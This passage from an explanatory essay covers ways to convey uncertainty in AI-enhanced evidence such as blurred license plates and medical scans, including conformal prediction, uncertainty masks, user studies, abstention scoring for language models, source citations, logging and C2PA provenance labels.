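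Calibrating on smears alone gives the answer "8 or B" again. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that give a separate guarantee for each group, but these need more data and require someone to choose the groups in advance. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual record without assumptions about the distribution. The researchers nevertheless found published work that calls conformal prediction "personalized" or "individualized". A witness would make the same mistake by telling a jury that this particular plate has a 90% chance of being in the set.

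The guarantee also fails when new records differ from the calibration set. Suppose a force calibrates the reader on daytime smears and then uses it at night, when the program wrongly gives the more likely character a probability of 0.95. The B then scores 0.95, far above the threshold of 0.6, so the set shrinks to just the 8, which may be right only 60% of the time. Some methods reweight the calibration cases to correct for this, but they require information about how the records have changed.

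### Guarantees for enlarged pictures

A picture has millions of pixels, so a list of every possible picture is useless. Two recent methods instead mask the regions that a viewer should not trust. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models* (Adame, Csillag and Goedert, 2025) presents one that works even for a commercial program whose inner workings are secret. It runs the program several times, measures how much each pixel varies, and masks the pixels that vary more than a threshold. Calibration sets that threshold so that the worst error outside the mask stays, on average, below a limit the user chooses.

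Controlling the error at the single worst pixel is a strict requirement. Adame and colleagues show examples with large masks and argue that the covered regions really were wrong. They got smaller masks by blurring both pictures before comparing them, so that isolated wrong pixels counted for less. Blurring is sensible for grass but dangerous for a license plate, because an 8 and a B differ by a few strokes and enough blur makes them nearly the same.

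They also examined what happens if the enlargement program was trained on some of the calibration pictures, which is hard to rule out for a model trained on much of the internet. If 20 of 100 calibration pictures had been in the training data, the guaranteed limit on the average worst error would rise by about a quarter.

Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution*, control the share of bad pixels that the mask misses. They trained a small second network to predict the error at each pixel and calibrated its threshold on videos of surgery and gut examinations. In the results below, a pixel counts as bad if its brightness is off by at least roughly 8% of the full range.

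| Pictures | Target for missed bad pixels | Actually missed | Share of picture masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, enlarged twofold | 10% | 10.8% | 2.7% |
| Surgery, enlarged twofold | 5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Gut, enlarged fourfold from noisy frames | 10% | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Gut, enlarged fourfold from noisy frames | 5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

At the same error level, the method of Adame and colleagues produced masks that covered almost the whole image. The new masks are far more usable, but only because they allow some misses. The missed 5% is an average over all the test videos, so most of it could fall in one patient's examination. The new method also treats pixels as separate cases, although pixels in one video tend to go wrong together, which may be why some results are slightly above target. Errors are defined only by brightness, so the mask gives a glare spot the same weight as an invented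 blood vessel.

### What people do with the displays

The most informative user study concerns breast scans, for which radiologists usually inject a contrast agent that makes tumours stand out. In *Dense Temporal Contrast Synthesis via Conditioned Latent Transport*, Joshi, Tsirikoglou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the scan after injection from the scan before it. Four radiologists judged 40 cases each. In 30% of these assessments, the radiologist said relying on the synthetic images would have led to a major change in treatment, so a good warning would be valuable.

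The team ran the model ten times with added noise and mapped the disagreement among the outputs. The map raised the radiologists' confidence in 32% of assessments and lowered it in 17%. When it lowered their confidence, they asked for a real injection 88% of the time. The changes tended to fit the difficulty of the case. In complex cases the map lowered confidence more often than it raised it (41% against 14%), and in simple cases it raised confidence more often.

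However, the radiologists hardly agreed about the map's effect, with agreement between 0.02 and 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also noted cases where the map showed high confidence over an image that was clinically wrong. Such errors could do real harm, because the map raised the radiologists' confidence about twice as often as it lowered it.

A bare number seems to help even less. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw pictures of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score. The score alone did not stop them from trusting wrong predictions too much, though five people and nine questions are only weak evidence. A larger problem is that users may not notice when the number itself is wrong. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports that only 26%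 of participants noticed when an AI system's stated confidence was too high. The rate of misuse, meaning reliance on the system when it was unwarranted, was 41% among people who saw overconfident AI and 28% among those who saw well-calibrated confidence. Users evidently can't be relied on to check whether the displayed confidence is accurate, so somebody has to measure its calibration before they see it.

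### Text that leaves a gap

A language model can decline to answer some questions without making its answers less realistic. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers, and they want developers to build this scoring into the popular tests that companies already compete on. They argue that a separate test for hallucination would do little while all the others still reward guessing. Several school and university entrance exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted points in the same way.

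OpenAI's summary of that paper in September 2025 gives an idea of the gains and costs. It compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model's share of right answers was two percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and its share of wrong answers was 49 points lower. The models differ in other ways too, so abstention may not explain the whole change. Under ordinary scoring, which counts only right answers, o4-mini scores higher. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. Even the newer model would have done better by declining every question, which scores zero, because more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

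Grading that gives credit only for complete answers also discourages partial ones. Kalai and colleagues give the example of answering a question about a birthday with "sometime in autumn" instead of "September 30". The vaguer answer is more likely to be true because it covers many dates, just as a conformal set includes several possible answers.

Reports and forms can show doubt by allowing blank fields. A police form could accept a question mark for one character of a license plate, or "not on the recording" for what a suspect was holding. It helps to mark missing information differently from unclear audio, since a second listener might be able to make out the unclear audio. A program that left every field blank would never invent anything, so testers must also count the blanks that it could have filled from the record. If an officer later fills a blank from memory, the form should show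 that the entry came from the officer.

### Links from claims to the source

Another design links each claim to the passage it came from. This makes the text somewhat longer and less fluent, but it lets a reader check any sentence in seconds. It works only if the passages support the claims. Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines in 2023 and found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Responses that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. Current systems may do much better, but the result shows why a tester has to open the links and not just count them.

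Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source. A person or another model has to judge whether a paraphrase follows from a passage, and that judgement can also be wrong. Links to the source don't show what has been left out.

The link should lead to the earliest record available. For a police report, it should lead to the relevant few seconds of audio, not just the transcript, because the transcript may also contain invented phrases.

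### What institutions can keep, log and test

None of these displays help much if the unprocessed record, such as a scanner's raw measurements or a compressed video file, is gone. Storage costs money, and recordings of people raise privacy concerns, so an institution also needs a rule for how long to keep unprocessed records.

The log should cover every run, including discarded ones, and record the model's exact version, the settings and any random numbers used. Disclosure then lets the people affected ask for the log, though neither logging nor disclosure makes the picture more accurate.

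Measuring a program's accuracy requires testing it on cases that resemble the one in hand and have known answers, as Puloka's lawyers could have done. If the program confuses an 8 with a B around 40% of the time, about 370 blurred pictures of known plates would be enough to measure that rate to within five percentage points. The same pictures can be used to calculate the likelihood ratio for court and, if the program has not seen them before, as the calibration set for a conformal display. The hard part is deciding which cases are similar enough. A test in dry weather is little guide to accuracy on a plate filmed through rain, and the other side's expert will look for such differences.

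### Provenance labels

Many companies now promote labels that record a file's history. The best-known standard, C2PA, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. A camera or editing program that follows the standard writes an entry for what it did, such as taking a photograph, cropping it or filling in part of it with AI. The program adds a digital fingerprint of the file and signs the entry with a cryptographic key. If someone later changes the file without adding an entry, the fingerprint no longer matches.

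A valid label is good evidence of what happened to the file, if one trusts whoever signed it, but it doesn't help determine whether the car had an 8 or a B. A program that enlarges the smear adds the same entry, "enlarged with AI", in either case, so the label's likelihood ratio between the two is 1. The label is useful because it shows the viewer whether the error rate for a clear photograph or for an enhanced smear applies to the crisp 8.

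Labels also depend on where an image's recorded history begins. If a phone fills in detail with a generative model and then signs the result as a new photograph, the signature is valid even though the plate number may be invented, and the label won't show that a model was used unless the phone's maker declares that step. A missing label means little, because a screenshot or an upload often removes it. A camera can also correctly sign an unedited picture of a car with forged plates.
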